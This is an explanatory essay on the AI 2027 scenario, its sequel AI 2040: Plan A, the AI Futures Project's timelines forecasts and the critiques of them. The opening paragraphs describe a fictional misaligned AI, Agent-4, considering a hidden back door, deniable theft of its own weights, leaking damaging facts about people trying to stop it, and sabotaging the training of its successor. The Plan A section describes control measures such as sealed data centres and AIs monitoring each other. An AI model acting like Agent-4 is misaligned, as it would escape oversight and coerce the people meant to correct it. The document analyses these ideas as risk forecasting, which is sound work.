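Dai also suggested quieter options for Agent-4, such as hiding a back door in the company's network, deniably letting a competitor steal its weights, or leaking damaging facts about the people who wanted to stop it. Kokotajlo said none of this had happened in the team's wargames, perhaps because the players lacked imagination. He found the ideas plausible but wasn't sure they were low-risk. He thought Dai's objection was the best the team had received.

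The four answers show that people might catch Agent-4 and shut it down, but they give little reason to expect this. According to a note in the AI Futures Project's text, OpenBrain also enlists Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people can't keep up with the research unaided. This adds a difficulty, since Agent-4 has been plotting to control its successor and is now helping to train its own replacement. The story depends on Agent-4 failing to sabotage that work.

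The AI Futures Project later published *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a separate scenario in which OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind. The scenario also drops the assumption that OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's misalignment and simply shuts it down.

### Does the slowdown ending recommend anything?

The AI Futures Project recommends the vote to slow down, but says it doesn't endorse many of the other choices in either branch. It calls the slowdown ending its best guess at how humanity might "muddle through" with luck, hard technical work and decent people winning power struggles. It adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something like this, and invites them to publish ten-page scenarios of their own.

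Readers could still easily take the ending as advice. People survive in only one of the two futures, and in that one the President merges the American companies, rejects compromise with China in favour of "We win, they lose", and succeeds. Because the story contains no better path, a disclaimer can do little to prevent that reading.

Alexander drew practical lessons from the scenario, though he offered them as his own opinions. He argued on Astral Codex Ten that if events moved this fast, there would be no time for a mass movement or new laws, and safety would depend on company leaders, their alignment teams and how loudly ordinary employees complained. He therefore opposed campaigns to get safety-minded people to quit AI companies, and wondered whether more of them should join. He warned readers to check this with people who had thought about it longer. He also wanted companies to publish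 their arguments that a system is safe, so that hundreds of people could examine them instead of tens.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The team saved its own recommendation for the July 2026 sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Larsen called the present course a "really scary status quo" and said the transition should take many years, perhaps a decade, instead of one year.

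*Plan A* starts from a situation much like the one in *AI 2027*, with the world heading for an intelligence explosion that nobody properly controls. It assumes that the United States has a wise and far-sighted government, while all other countries must behave believably, including by cheating when that benefits them. This assumption allows an American president to propose the kind of deal that stalls in the slowdown ending. There, diplomats in December 2027 already discuss inspectors and tamper-resistant monitoring devices for chips, and their engineers think such a system could work. They do nothing because neither government trusts the other or wants to look as if it is giving in.

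Alexander outlined the plan on Astral Codex Ten. China agrees because it shares many of America's fears and is losing the race, so it would benefit from an enforced tie. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and few factories can make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and data centres' heavy power use. The team estimates that the countries could find 98.5% of them. All these chips go into licensed data centres that both sides can inspect, using monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop. Alexander had recently recommended grants to organisations working on this technology.

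With the chips under control, companies continue to build and sell AI, but only up to a capability limit that both countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they pause at AIs about as capable as the greatest human experts. Safety at this stage doesn't depend on the AIs being aligned, because they work in sealed data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries watch everything they do. People can still read their reasoning, since no race forces anyone to adopt neuralese. Billions of these AIs work on alignment. Around 2040, once people are very sure the problem is solved, they give aligned AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons and coups, while human governments continue to make policy. The story then moves quickly to superintelligence, but Alexander says this is just for narrative flow, and that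 people should wait until 2100 if the AIs think it would take that long to be sure.

Going too slowly also carries risks under the plan. Arms treaties break down, and Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The team calculates that China could build a dangerous military AI in somewhat more than a decade if it secretly kept the missing 1.5% of chips. Better chips and algorithms would also keep making dangerous AI cheaper to train, until someone could do it on equipment too small for inspectors to find.

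Alexander begins his case for *Plan A* by explaining why he had despaired. He feared an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but he also thought that stopping technological progress had historically been one of the worst things a society could do. The plan seemed to him to avoid both. It slows AI, but the economy still grows by double or even triple digits each year, and he imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. He thinks this should satisfy both people who want faster progress and people who fear it. He also relays Kokotajlo's argument that the plan is meant as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician proposes banning data centres or cutting safety rules to beat China, voters can ask where that leads and whether it is as good as *Plan A*.

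A reader of the team's announcement objected that the hardest part, the politics, is hidden in the assumptions. By 2028, American leaders would have to accept that superintelligence is coming and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China, two ideas that sound absurd to most politicians. The reader also asked why a government that believed all this would leave the technology to private companies when it could take them over. The question of ownership matters less, because inspectors could monitor a data centre whoever owned it. The objection about politics is harder to answer. Alexander openly says that America is wise "by narrative fiat", and he calls the AI forecasters who advise voters the team's "excuse" for the political will behind the plan's later reforms. A plan that no government is likely to adopt can still be a useful standard for judging other proposals, but the team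 has not shown how to get a government to adopt this one.

Other readers of Astral Codex Ten asked what would happen if AI progressed slowly. Alexander had written that he would then be wrong about everything and none of it would really matter. One reader answered that it would matter, because the controls would delay useful inventions for no reason and weaken our best means of dealing with other problems. Another replied that AI could still concentrate power or gradually push people aside even if it never tried to take over. That risk is a good reason for some oversight but a weaker reason to limit what AI can do. The limit would do less harm if progress were slow, since AI would take longer to reach it, but countries would still have to pay for inspections and accept controls on chips.

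## Building the timelines forecast

Lifland and Jurkovic's timelines forecast, published with the scenario, estimates when a leading AI company will have a superhuman coder for its own use. They chose coding because, as Lifland told AXRP, AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, so the date of that step largely determines when AGI arrives. They assumed that no pandemic, nuclear war or similar catastrophe would happen, that neither governments nor companies would deliberately slow AI down, and that chip supplies would hold up.

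In 2024 the team had little to extrapolate from. Kokotajlo thought AIs were already very good at most things except tasks with many steps, and that companies had barely begun training them for these. If trends continued, every benchmark he knew of would reach its maximum score by around 2026 or 2027. METR's measurements of time horizons gave the team a trend they could extend further. Lifland's median for AGI was in the mid-2030s a year before the scenario came out, and about 2031 after he had worked on the forecast.

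Lifland and Jurkovic built two models. One extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AIs can handle until it reaches the length required of a superhuman coder. The other predicts when AIs will master a benchmark of research engineering, then adds time for each way real work is harder.

Most inputs are 80% ranges. The computer draws a value from each range, works out a date, and repeats this many times to get a spread of dates. The ranges are mostly *lognormal*, so the median is the square root of the product of the two ends. For example, Lifland thought it would take 1 to 48 months to make a capable AI coder fast and cheap enough, so his median is √(1 × 48), or about 6.9 months.

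### Why AIs have time horizons

A time horizon is an unusual measure of ability, because human skill doesn't depend much on the length of a task. A good programmer, for example, can write both short and long programs. The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a post for general readers that Alexander wrote or co-wrote, explains why AIs are different. Companies train them mostly on very short tasks, such as predicting the next word, because these are easy to grade and a data centre can run billions of them. Neither AIs nor people can practise founding a company a billion times, but people learn from far fewer examples and have inherited the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution.

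The post recommends watching Claude, Anthropic's AI model, play Pokémon. Claude spends hours wandering through levels that a person could finish in minutes, forgets where it is and repeats what it has already done. METR's tests showed a similar weakness. People usually did better on a hard task when they had more time, but AIs stopped improving.

If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, AIs would manage day-long tasks in 2028, week-long tasks in 2030 and year-long tasks around 2035. METR chose one month of work, about 167 hours, as the level at which AI might transform the economy, partly because new employees take about that long to become useful. AIs would reach that level in 2030 on the seven-month trend, or in 2027 on the faster trend of 2024 and early 2025.

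Nobody knows the human time horizon, so Lifland and Jurkovic could not simply extend the trend to that point and had to estimate the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. The people who took METR's tests had a horizon of only about 90 minutes by METR's own definition, but in his post, Alexander attributes this to their unwillingness to spend months on artificial tasks for limited pay.

### Extending the trend

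The table below gives the main inputs to the time-horizon model. All task lengths are in working time, so a year means 2,000 hours.

| Input | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon in early 2025, at 80% success | 15 minutes | None; a single figure |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs (Lifland) | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
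| Horizon a superhuman coder needs (Jurkovic) | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 years |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of companies' unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

The 15-minute figure is METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model at the time. The doubling time is a compromise between the longer and more recent trends. METR's data showed a doubling time of seven months from 2019 to 2025 and 3.5 months from 2024 onward, though few models had come out in that shorter period. Progress on SWE-bench Verified, another coding benchmark, showed one of 2.5 months. Lifland and Jurkovic thought the longer trends were more robust but gave the recent ones considerable weight.

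They disagreed far more about the horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland thought it would have to complete real projects that take the best programmers about six months. But METR's tasks come with clearer feedback than most real work, and the people who set the human times were neither the best programmers nor familiar with the code. On problems in METR's own code, outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it. Lifland therefore raised his requirement from six months to ten years on METR's scale. His range went up to 1,200 years, which reflects how unsure he was that METR's tests measure the skills that matter.

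Jurkovic thought an AI with a one-month horizon could already automate large parts of AI research with a little help from people. He also pointed out that if METR's human testers scored a horizon of only 90 minutes, an AI that reached that level might outperform people at many coding tasks. Starting from a 15-minute horizon, an AI would need about 10 doublings to meet Jurkovic's requirement and about 16 to meet Lifland's.

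### Exponential or superexponential?

The two forecasters also had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the one before. Lifland gave a 45% chance to exponential growth, in which doublings always take the same time, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each takes 10% less time than the last. He gave the remaining 10% to subexponential growth, in which each takes 10% more. Jurkovic's weights were 50%, 40% and 10%. The model adds the effect of AI speeding up research separately, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially in calendar time.

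Suppose the first doubling takes a time D and each later one takes r times as long as the one before. The time for N doublings is then

T = D + Dr + Dr² + … + Dr^(N−1).

Multiplying both sides by r gives the same sum moved along by one term:

rT = Dr + Dr² + … + Dr^N.

Subtracting this from the first line cancels everything except D and Dr^N, so T(1 − r) = D(1 − r^N), and

T = D(1 − r^N)/(1 − r).

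If r is less than 1, r^N shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the doublings never take longer than D/(1 − r) in total, however many there are.

Suppose D is 4 months and r is 0.9. Ten doublings then take about 26 months, compared with 40 months at a constant rate. Because each doubling is faster than the last, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months in total. An AI that starts with a 15-minute horizon reaches a horizon of about 24 hours of work after 20 months, about 470 working years after 36 months, and infinity after 40 months.

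The next table uses the forecast's median doubling time of 4.5 months. It leaves out the speed-up from AI research and the other adjustments.

| Growth | Time for 10 doublings (Jurkovic) | Time for 16 doublings (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential (r = 0.9) | 29 months | 37 months |
| Exponential (r = 1) | 45 months | 72 months |
| Subexponential (r = 1.1) | 72 months | 162 months |

With exponential growth, Lifland's stricter requirement adds 27 months to Jurkovic's date. With superexponential growth it adds only 8 months, even though Lifland's ten-year horizon is about 80 times as long as Jurkovic's 1.5 months. The shape of the curve therefore matters more than the disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs. The limit of D/(1 − r) also stays the same whatever the starting horizon, which critics later attacked.

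### Why longer tasks might get easier

When the forecast came out, Lifland and Jurkovic gave two main reasons for expecting superexponential growth. Progress had apparently sped up since 2024, and for people the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. They weren't sure that the second reason applied to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

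Lifland later developed two arguments at greater length on AXRP and in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, a December 2025 post. One concerns an AI that is better than the best humans at every coding task. If the AI almost always succeeds at anything a person could do, however long the person would take, its success rate never falls to 80%, so its horizon is infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity in a finite time, so if people eventually build this AI, the horizon's growth must become superexponential at some point.

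This depends on how one defines a task's length. Lifland means the time a person would need to complete it, so an AI with an infinite horizon has to solve only the problems that people can solve. If length instead meant something like the number of steps, there would always be tasks too hard for any AI, and the argument would fail.

Even with Lifland's definition, an AI could beat people at everything and still have a finite horizon if its success rate kept falling on longer tasks. The original forecast mentioned this possibility in a footnote but left it open. Lifland later tried to settle the question with a thought experiment about human programmers working 100 times faster than normal, who could make 100 attempts at a project in the time a normal programmer needs for one. If each attempt independently has a chance p of success, and they can tell when they have succeeded, the chance that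 at least one attempt works is 1 − (1 − p)^100. This exceeds 80% if p is above about 1.6%. Lifland expects a superintelligence to be more like a programmer working a million times faster, who would need a chance of only 1.6 in a million per attempt. The thought experiment made him more confident that horizons will eventually become infinite, though he still thought a finite limit possible.

His other argument is that going from one-minute to five-minute tasks means learning many separate pieces of knowledge, while going from 100-year to 500-year tasks takes few new skills. An AI that can already do a 100-year task must be good at making plans, breaking work into parts and noticing mistakes. These abilities help at every stage of a long project, so a small improvement in them can bring repeated benefits. Alexander's post makes the same point with Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook by combining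 ordinary skills, such as programming and raising money, with the ability to learn new ones and decide which to use, rather than by using a single twenty-year skill. Lifland admitted that he had trouble putting this argument in a formally sound way.

These are reasonable arguments for superexponential growth eventually, but they don't show that it had begun by 2025 or that each doubling should take 10% less time. Growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before superintelligence and then accelerate sharply. Lifland considers such a sudden change possible but unlikely. If he is right, AIs' success rates should start to fall less steeply as tasks get longer, and he told AXRP in 2026 that this was perhaps not happening yet. Intuitively, he expects the effect to become substantial for tasks of several weeks or months. He recognised that a formula that makes doublings shorter from 15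 minutes onward is too aggressive for short tasks.

He chose the 10% figure crudely, because it seemed "roughly reasonable", and the original model did not include any uncertainty about it. The figure has a large effect on the result. For the team's later model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing the equivalent number alone could move the forecast date for full automation of coding from 2028 to 2049.

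### From progress to dates

The formula gives an amount of progress, measured in months at the 2024 pace. To turn this into a date, Lifland and Jurkovic had to estimate how much AI would speed up research before the superhuman coder arrived.

They put the progress multiplier for algorithms at about 1.1 in early 2025. Lifland's median estimate of the multiplier when a superhuman coder arrives was 8.5, with a range of 2.5 to 40, and Jurkovic's was 5.5, with a range of 2 to 20. They intended the part of the multiplier above 1 to grow exponentially as AI progressed toward a superhuman coder. With Lifland's medians, that part would be √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 0.87, at the halfway point, for a multiplier of 1.87. The published code mistakenly made the multiplier rise faster than this, and the error came to light after critics examined the code.

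The multiplier applies only to the half of AI progress that comes from algorithms, so a multiplier of 8.5 makes overall progress (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast. The authors also expected investment and the number of researchers to grow more slowly from about 2028 or 2029 if no superhuman coder had arrived by then, since companies couldn't keep expanding so quickly.

A rough calculation with Jurkovic's medians shows how the parts fit together. With superexponential growth, ten doublings take 29 months and making the AI fast and cheap takes another 4, or 33 months in total at the 2024 rate of progress. If the multiplier rises as the authors intended, AI's help shortens this to about 23 calendar months. Unreleased models are 1.2 months ahead of public ones, which leaves about 22 months. Counting from March 2025, the company gets its superhuman coder in January 2027. With exponential growth,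 the same calculation gives December 2027.

Lifland later decided that this method exaggerated the speed-up, because it did not account for discoveries getting harder as researchers use up the easy ones. The team's replacement, *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model* (2025), puts full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it predicts less help from AI before that point.

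### Benchmarks and gaps

The second model starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR designed. In one typical task, the AI tries to speed up a piece of machine-learning code, and a program scores the result. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one because an AI could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it.

The typical human tester scored 0.12 on the benchmark after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. The forecasters counted the benchmark as *saturated* at a score of 1.5, which they thought was about equal to the best human's average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to past AI scores, assuming that it would level off at around 2, and the curve reached 1.5 in 2026. They then used their judgement to adjust this date. Jurkovic's 80%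 range ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch gave September 2025 to January 2031.

An AI that saturates RE-Bench still can't do an engineer's job, because the benchmark's tasks take about eight hours, involve little code and let the AI check its score at any time. "Timelines Forecast" lists the remaining gaps between such an AI and a superhuman coder, then estimates how many months each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress.

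| Gap to close after RE-Bench | Lifland (months) | Jurkovic (months) | FutureSearch (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without ready-made tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
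| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The estimate of the gap for longer tasks again uses METR's time horizons. Lifland guessed that an AI that had just saturated RE-Bench would succeed at 60% of eight-hour tasks, which implies an 80% horizon of about two and a half hours. The next milestone requires a horizon of roughly two to four weeks, or about five more doublings. At about three months per doubling by then, that would take about 15 months. Lifland's median in the full simulation is 18 months.

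The other gaps depend more on judgement. For complex codebases, Lifland treated the extra code as equal to two more doublings at three months each. He then halved the six-month total because the tasks would be getting harder in only this one way.

The forecasters disagreed most about how long AIs would take to become able to work without ready-made tests. Lifland thought an AI able to carry out long projects should adapt fairly easily to vaguer ones, because it would already have had to handle many vague steps. But he also noticed that AIs kept improving faster on neatly scored tasks than on real work, and he put the upper end of his range at 45 months. FutureSearch pointed out that AIs working on RE-Bench checked their score about 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked 3.4 times. This suggests that the AIs succeeded partly by trying small changes and seeing which ones scored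 better, a method that doesn't work without a score.

The simulation usually makes the gaps all large or all small, since an AI that has unexpected trouble with one kind of work will probably have trouble with the others. It then adds the gaps, applies the speed-up from AI research and subtracts the lead of unreleased AI models, much as in the first model.

Lifland gave the second model considerably more weight than the first. The second model treats each difficulty separately, while the first combines them all into a required time horizon of ten years. Separating the difficulties makes it easier to see where the forecasters disagree, but it doesn't give them much more evidence. The authors said they had better data for time horizons and costs than for the other gaps, and that no existing benchmark could test whether an AI had closed those other gaps.

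### The results

| Model | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the time-horizon trend | August 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | No forecast |
| Benchmarks and gaps | December 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | October 2027 (2025 to 2044) | January 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |

The table shows each median, with the 80% range in brackets. Lifland's single most likely year was 2026 in the first model and 2027 in the second. Each forecaster's overall median, which also accounts for events outside the models, was later than any of their results here. Lifland thought what the models left out was more likely to delay a superhuman coder than to bring it forward. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch said it had added about a year because governments might step in, China might invade Taiwan, or companies might run into trouble or put other goals first.

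Alexander's post presents the agreement on 2027 more cheerfully. It says that both forecasters' results peaked around that year, that "some other stuff" did too, and that the team therefore named the scenario *AI 2027*. This is funny but misleading, since the team had set the story in 2027 before building these models. Alexander is more careful in the footnotes, where he calls it "kind of a coincidence" that METR's faster trend also pointed to 2027. METR was predicting a less capable AI, and the team's model reached its more demanding goal at about the same time only because it gave more weight to superexponential growth.

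A few days after the post came out, results from METR's method became available for OpenAI's newest models. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that these models landed on "the faster curve we predicted" instead of the seven-month trend, and said this seemed to support one of the team's predictions. Kokotajlo also thought the results were consistent with superexponential growth, but said it was much too early to tell.

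The results were some evidence against the seven-month trend. They could hardly show that doublings were getting shorter, because over a few months a fast exponential curve looks almost the same as a superexponential one. If the first doubling takes four months, the exponential curve grows 8-fold in a year and the superexponential one about 10-fold, a difference that is easy to miss in noisy data. The team later accepted that the results were only minor evidence, mostly about the speed of doubling. It also acknowledged that the curve in Alexander's graph was a simplified illustration that didn't come from the timelines model.

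## Explaining what the year 2027 meant

Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, had a median of 2027 for AGI from December 2022 until February 2025, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). He then moved it to 2028, two months before the scenario came out, so by publication he thought its date was a little early. He said the main reason was Lifland and Jurkovic's argument about the gaps between benchmarks and real work, which they were developing in research meant to support the scenario. He also suspected that slower gains from training ever larger models had already shaped his intuitions.

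The team kept the story in 2027 anyway. Lifland later said in an online discussion that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, not an average of the team's. He thought giving one person the final say worked better than writing the story by committee. In hindsight, he said, it would have been reasonable to push for a date between his own and Kokotajlo's, but 2027 had seemed plausible enough that he didn't really consider it.

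Alexander subtitled his launch post on Astral Codex Ten "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", and suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". That means the team saw about a 20% chance of events moving at least this fast. The description suits the team as a whole better than Kokotajlo, whose median was only a year later than the story's dates and who presumably put the chance above 20%.

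### Which event, and whose date?

The year also stood for different events. Alexander told Patel, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that the team named the scenario after 2027 because that is when AI research assistants start to yield results and the intelligence explosion is fully under way. He put AGI in 2027 and superintelligence potentially in 2028. On AXRP in 2026, even Lifland hesitated over whether Kokotajlo's original median of 2027 had been for AGI or superintelligence, and then suggested 2030 for superintelligence.

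The table compares the story's dates with the medians that members of the team stated around the time of the launch.

| | Superhuman coder | Intelligence explosion | AGI | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario | March 2027 | During 2027 | Mid-2027 | December 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | – | 2028 | 2028 | – |
| Jurkovic | 2028 | – | Second half of 2028 | – |
| Lifland | 2030 | – | 2031 | – |
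| Alexander | – | Late 2020s or early 2030s | – | – |

Alexander gave his range for "other members of the team (including me)", so it also covers Larsen and Dean. Jurkovic's date for AGI comes from a reply, apparently his own, to *Thoughts on AI 2027*. The reply addressed the essay's guess that nobody associated with the scenario, except perhaps Jurkovic, expected events to go as fast as the scenario depicts. According to the reply, he didn't either.

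Comparing dates from different columns can make people seem to have disagreed or changed their minds when they have done neither. Lifland, for example, got his AGI date by adding a year to his date for a superhuman coder. Someone who saw "2030" in one interview and "2031" in another might think he had become more cautious.

### How the likeliest year can come before the median

Adding dates to the team's example of three shocks shows how the median can be later than the mode. Suppose that a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have an independent 30% chance of happening, and that AGI arrives in 2027 if none of them does. A crash would delay AGI by one year, unrest by two and a war by four, and the delays add up. The lengths of the delays are invented for illustration.

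| AGI arrives | What happened | Chance | Chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | No shocks | 34.3% | 34.3% |
| 2028 | Crash | 14.7% | 49.0% |
| 2029 | Unrest | 14.7% | 63.7% |
| 2030 | Crash and unrest | 6.3% | 70.0% |
| 2031 | War | 14.7% | 84.7% |
| 2032 | War and crash | 6.3% | 91.0% |
| 2033 | War and unrest | 6.3% | 97.3% |
| 2034 | All three | 2.7% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, which is more than twice as likely as any other year. The median is 2029, the first year by which AGI is more likely than not. A writer who has to choose one of these eight stories and wants the best chance of being right should choose the first, even though it is probably wrong.

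Soon after the launch, a reader called Yitzi wrote an alternative scenario in which all three shocks happen and delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The AI Futures Project replied that it wasn't sure it was "ready for that much excitement", but agreed that this could happen.

The result assumes that the delays differ in length and that the shocks are independent. If every shock caused a delay of exactly two years, the three ways of having a single shock would all lead to 2029, which would then have a 44.1% chance and be both the mode and the median. The shocks may also be linked, since a war over Taiwan would probably crash the markets too. If shocks tend to come together, the chance of having none is higher than 34.3%. At the extreme, if either all three happen or none do, the scenario with no shocks has a 70% chance, and 2027 is both the mode and the median. The example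 therefore shows how the team's mode could come before its median, but not how far apart they should have been.

In the online discussion, a reader still found it slightly disingenuous to set the story in the most likely year when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Lifland answered that the choice was fair if that year fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. By Alexander's estimate, the scenario falls just inside that range. Another participant compared it to planning a project. Someone who expects a job to take six months may only be able to list four months of steps, because the other two are for delays they can't identify in advance. The list is still easier for a colleague to follow and criticise.

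### Other titles

A critic whom the team had interviewed for advice early in the project later complained that the title would cost the authors credibility when 2027 arrived. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have chosen another title if the critic had objected before the launch. "AI 2027" hadn't been his own first choice. In a team survey, he had ranked three others highest:

1. "What 2027 Looks Like", which echoed his 2021 post and, in a way, kept its promise to finish the story
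2. "Crunchtime 2027"
3. "What Superintelligence Looks Like"

Discussions with others had convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". He later thought that only the third option would have been better than the chosen title, and he did use it as an unofficial subtitle. But it came with the web address superintelligence2027.com, and another participant pointed out that it would have misdescribed the scenario, which has only about seven paragraphs on what superintelligence is like and is mostly about how and when it arrives.

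Kokotajlo offered only a fairly limited defence of the title, arguing that most of the alternatives had the same fault and that the team had been open to changing it. Someone who thought the timelines too aggressive defended it more strongly, arguing that if AI is obviously no ordinary technology by the end of 2027, few people will hold the title against the team, and if it still looks ordinary, calling the scenario "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped.

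Lifland agreed that the team should judge such choices by their effects on the public. He said how well the date would spread had not been an explicit consideration. He thought he had given some weight to the argument that people needed to hear that things could get crazy very soon, but wasn't sure it had affected his decision. The reader who had questioned the date thought a later one would serve that purpose better, because 2030 already sounded extremely soon to most people, and once 2027 had passed without superintelligence, many would dismiss the authors and miss their point.

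### Misreadings and corrections

The trouble over the date started well before 2027. In *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, Douthat (2025) questioned Kokotajlo six weeks after the scenario's launch. The New York Times published the transcript under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

The scenario's website did not do enough to prevent this. Its first footnote explained that 2027 was the mode, but few readers open footnotes. A box in the main text describes AIs going from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at everything "over the course of 2027", and calls this "roughly our median guess". The guess is about the speed of the change, since the sentence goes on to say it could happen five times slower or faster. But the year appears next to the word "median", so even a careful reader could take 2027 for the median date.

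On 22 November 2025, almost eight months after publication, the AI Futures Project added a note to the introduction. The authors wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would be built, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". Giving the whole team one most likely year simplifies a little, since Lifland told AXRP that the members all saw 2027 as one of the most likely years or close to the most likely.

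A month later the team released its new timelines model, and several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world. Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleague Brendan Halstead responded with the January post, in which the AI Futures Project listed three kinds of error:

- The Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror implied that the team had been confident of reaching some milestone in 2027.
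- The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with the new model's output for median inputs. The Post also compared it with Kokotajlo's new medians.
- The same four papers treated the forecast shown by default on the new model's website as Kokotajlo's, although it used Lifland's inputs.

The second and third errors both exaggerate how much the forecasts changed. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. Comparing Kokotajlo's mode with Lifland's new median gives a delay of about eight years, at least twice the actual change in either man's forecast. Inc's headline, "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027", was wrong even as a description of the story, in which people die in 2030 and only in one of the two endings.

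The team accepted some of the blame, admitting that the comparison was "tricky" because it had not reported its old medians or new mode very prominently. It also changed the model's website to show Kokotajlo's forecast by default. In the comments on the post, one author said they had written to every publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied any mistake in its article.

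The team was right about the errors, but the Guardian and the others had made a predictable mistake. They subtracted the year in the title from the later year in a new forecast. To compare the forecasts correctly, they would have had to find the old medians in a footnote, a supplement or Alexander's blog.

### Did Alexander change his mind?

In June 2026, after a "minor spat" with someone who had misinterpreted his beliefs about AI, Alexander published a list of them in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*. He defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He assumed no catastrophe, such as a nuclear war, and no international pause in AI research.

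He reasoned that AI was already in some sense clever enough for most of this work, but was still confused, prone to making things up and bad at acting on its own. METR's time horizons suggested that it was improving fast enough to reach human level near the early end of his range. He was most uncertain about how much AI would speed up its own development. Progress might "go vertical" once AI researchers were plentiful, or stall for lack of computing power.

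Alexander mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project's current forecasts, which the group had brought forward by about a year and a half that spring. Where its members disagreed, he preferred Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's. He tended to agree with Lifland in conversation, and he couldn't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument that a shortage of computing power wouldn't slow improvements in algorithms. He also admitted to a "cowardly" preference for staying closer to what other people thought.

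He also expected a much slower takeoff than the scenario's. He gave only a 25% chance that AI would surpass the top human geniuses in most fields within a year of AGI, and his median estimate was four years. His median for a stronger form of superintelligence, able to advance technology by a century in a single year, was ten years after AGI.

He described his "modal scenario" as AGI in 2031, but he can't have meant the mode in the strict sense used above. By his numbers, there was a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, so either 2026 or 2027 must have at least 12.5%. There was another 25% chance across the seven years from 2028 to 2034, and 2031 would need more than half of that to be the most likely year. He probably meant a typical story. Many people use the word that way, which is one reason "2027 was our mode" was always going to be hard to explain.

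In a footnote, Alexander asked whether he had changed his mind since *AI 2027* and answered "No". He quoted his line in the launch post about medians "later in the 2020s or early 2030s" and his remark at the time that there was "only like 20% chance" of things going as fast as in the scenario. He still considered its timeline plausible, "albeit slightly faster than my median".

The quotations support him on the main point. He never presented 2027 as his own median, and the 20% chance he gave in 2025 fits well with the 25% he gave in 2026, particularly since AGI would be easier to reach by 2027 than the scenario's superintelligence. He had also said in 2025 that he expected automation to progress more slowly than in the scenario.

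His median is harder to compare, because he gave only a range in 2025. On most readings, 2034 is just outside "early 2030s", and the phrase "our 3-5 year timeline" in the launch post suggests 2028 to 2030. The difference might be one of definition, since the 2025 range was for the intelligence explosion and an AI could speed up research before it could do 90% of office work. Or his estimate might have moved a few years later without his noticing. Either way, "slightly faster" understates a gap of seven years.

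## Checking the timelines model: the published critiques and the replies

The AI Futures Project published the code behind its timelines forecast and offered money to anyone who found mistakes. Peter Johnson, who posts on Reddit as Mambo-12345, was testing the code within weeks of the launch. In June 2025, titotal published a critique almost as long as the forecast's write-up. The team paid each of them $500. According to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the fixes they prompted and a few small ones by the team moved Lifland's median for a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029 in the time-horizon model. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

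### "A sloth with an abacus"

Johnson objected that the forecast hardly depended on how capable AI was at the start. He cut the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, and reran the simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still around mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The AI Futures Project summarized his complaint on its blog as the claim that even "a sloth with an abacus" would get to AGI within a few years.

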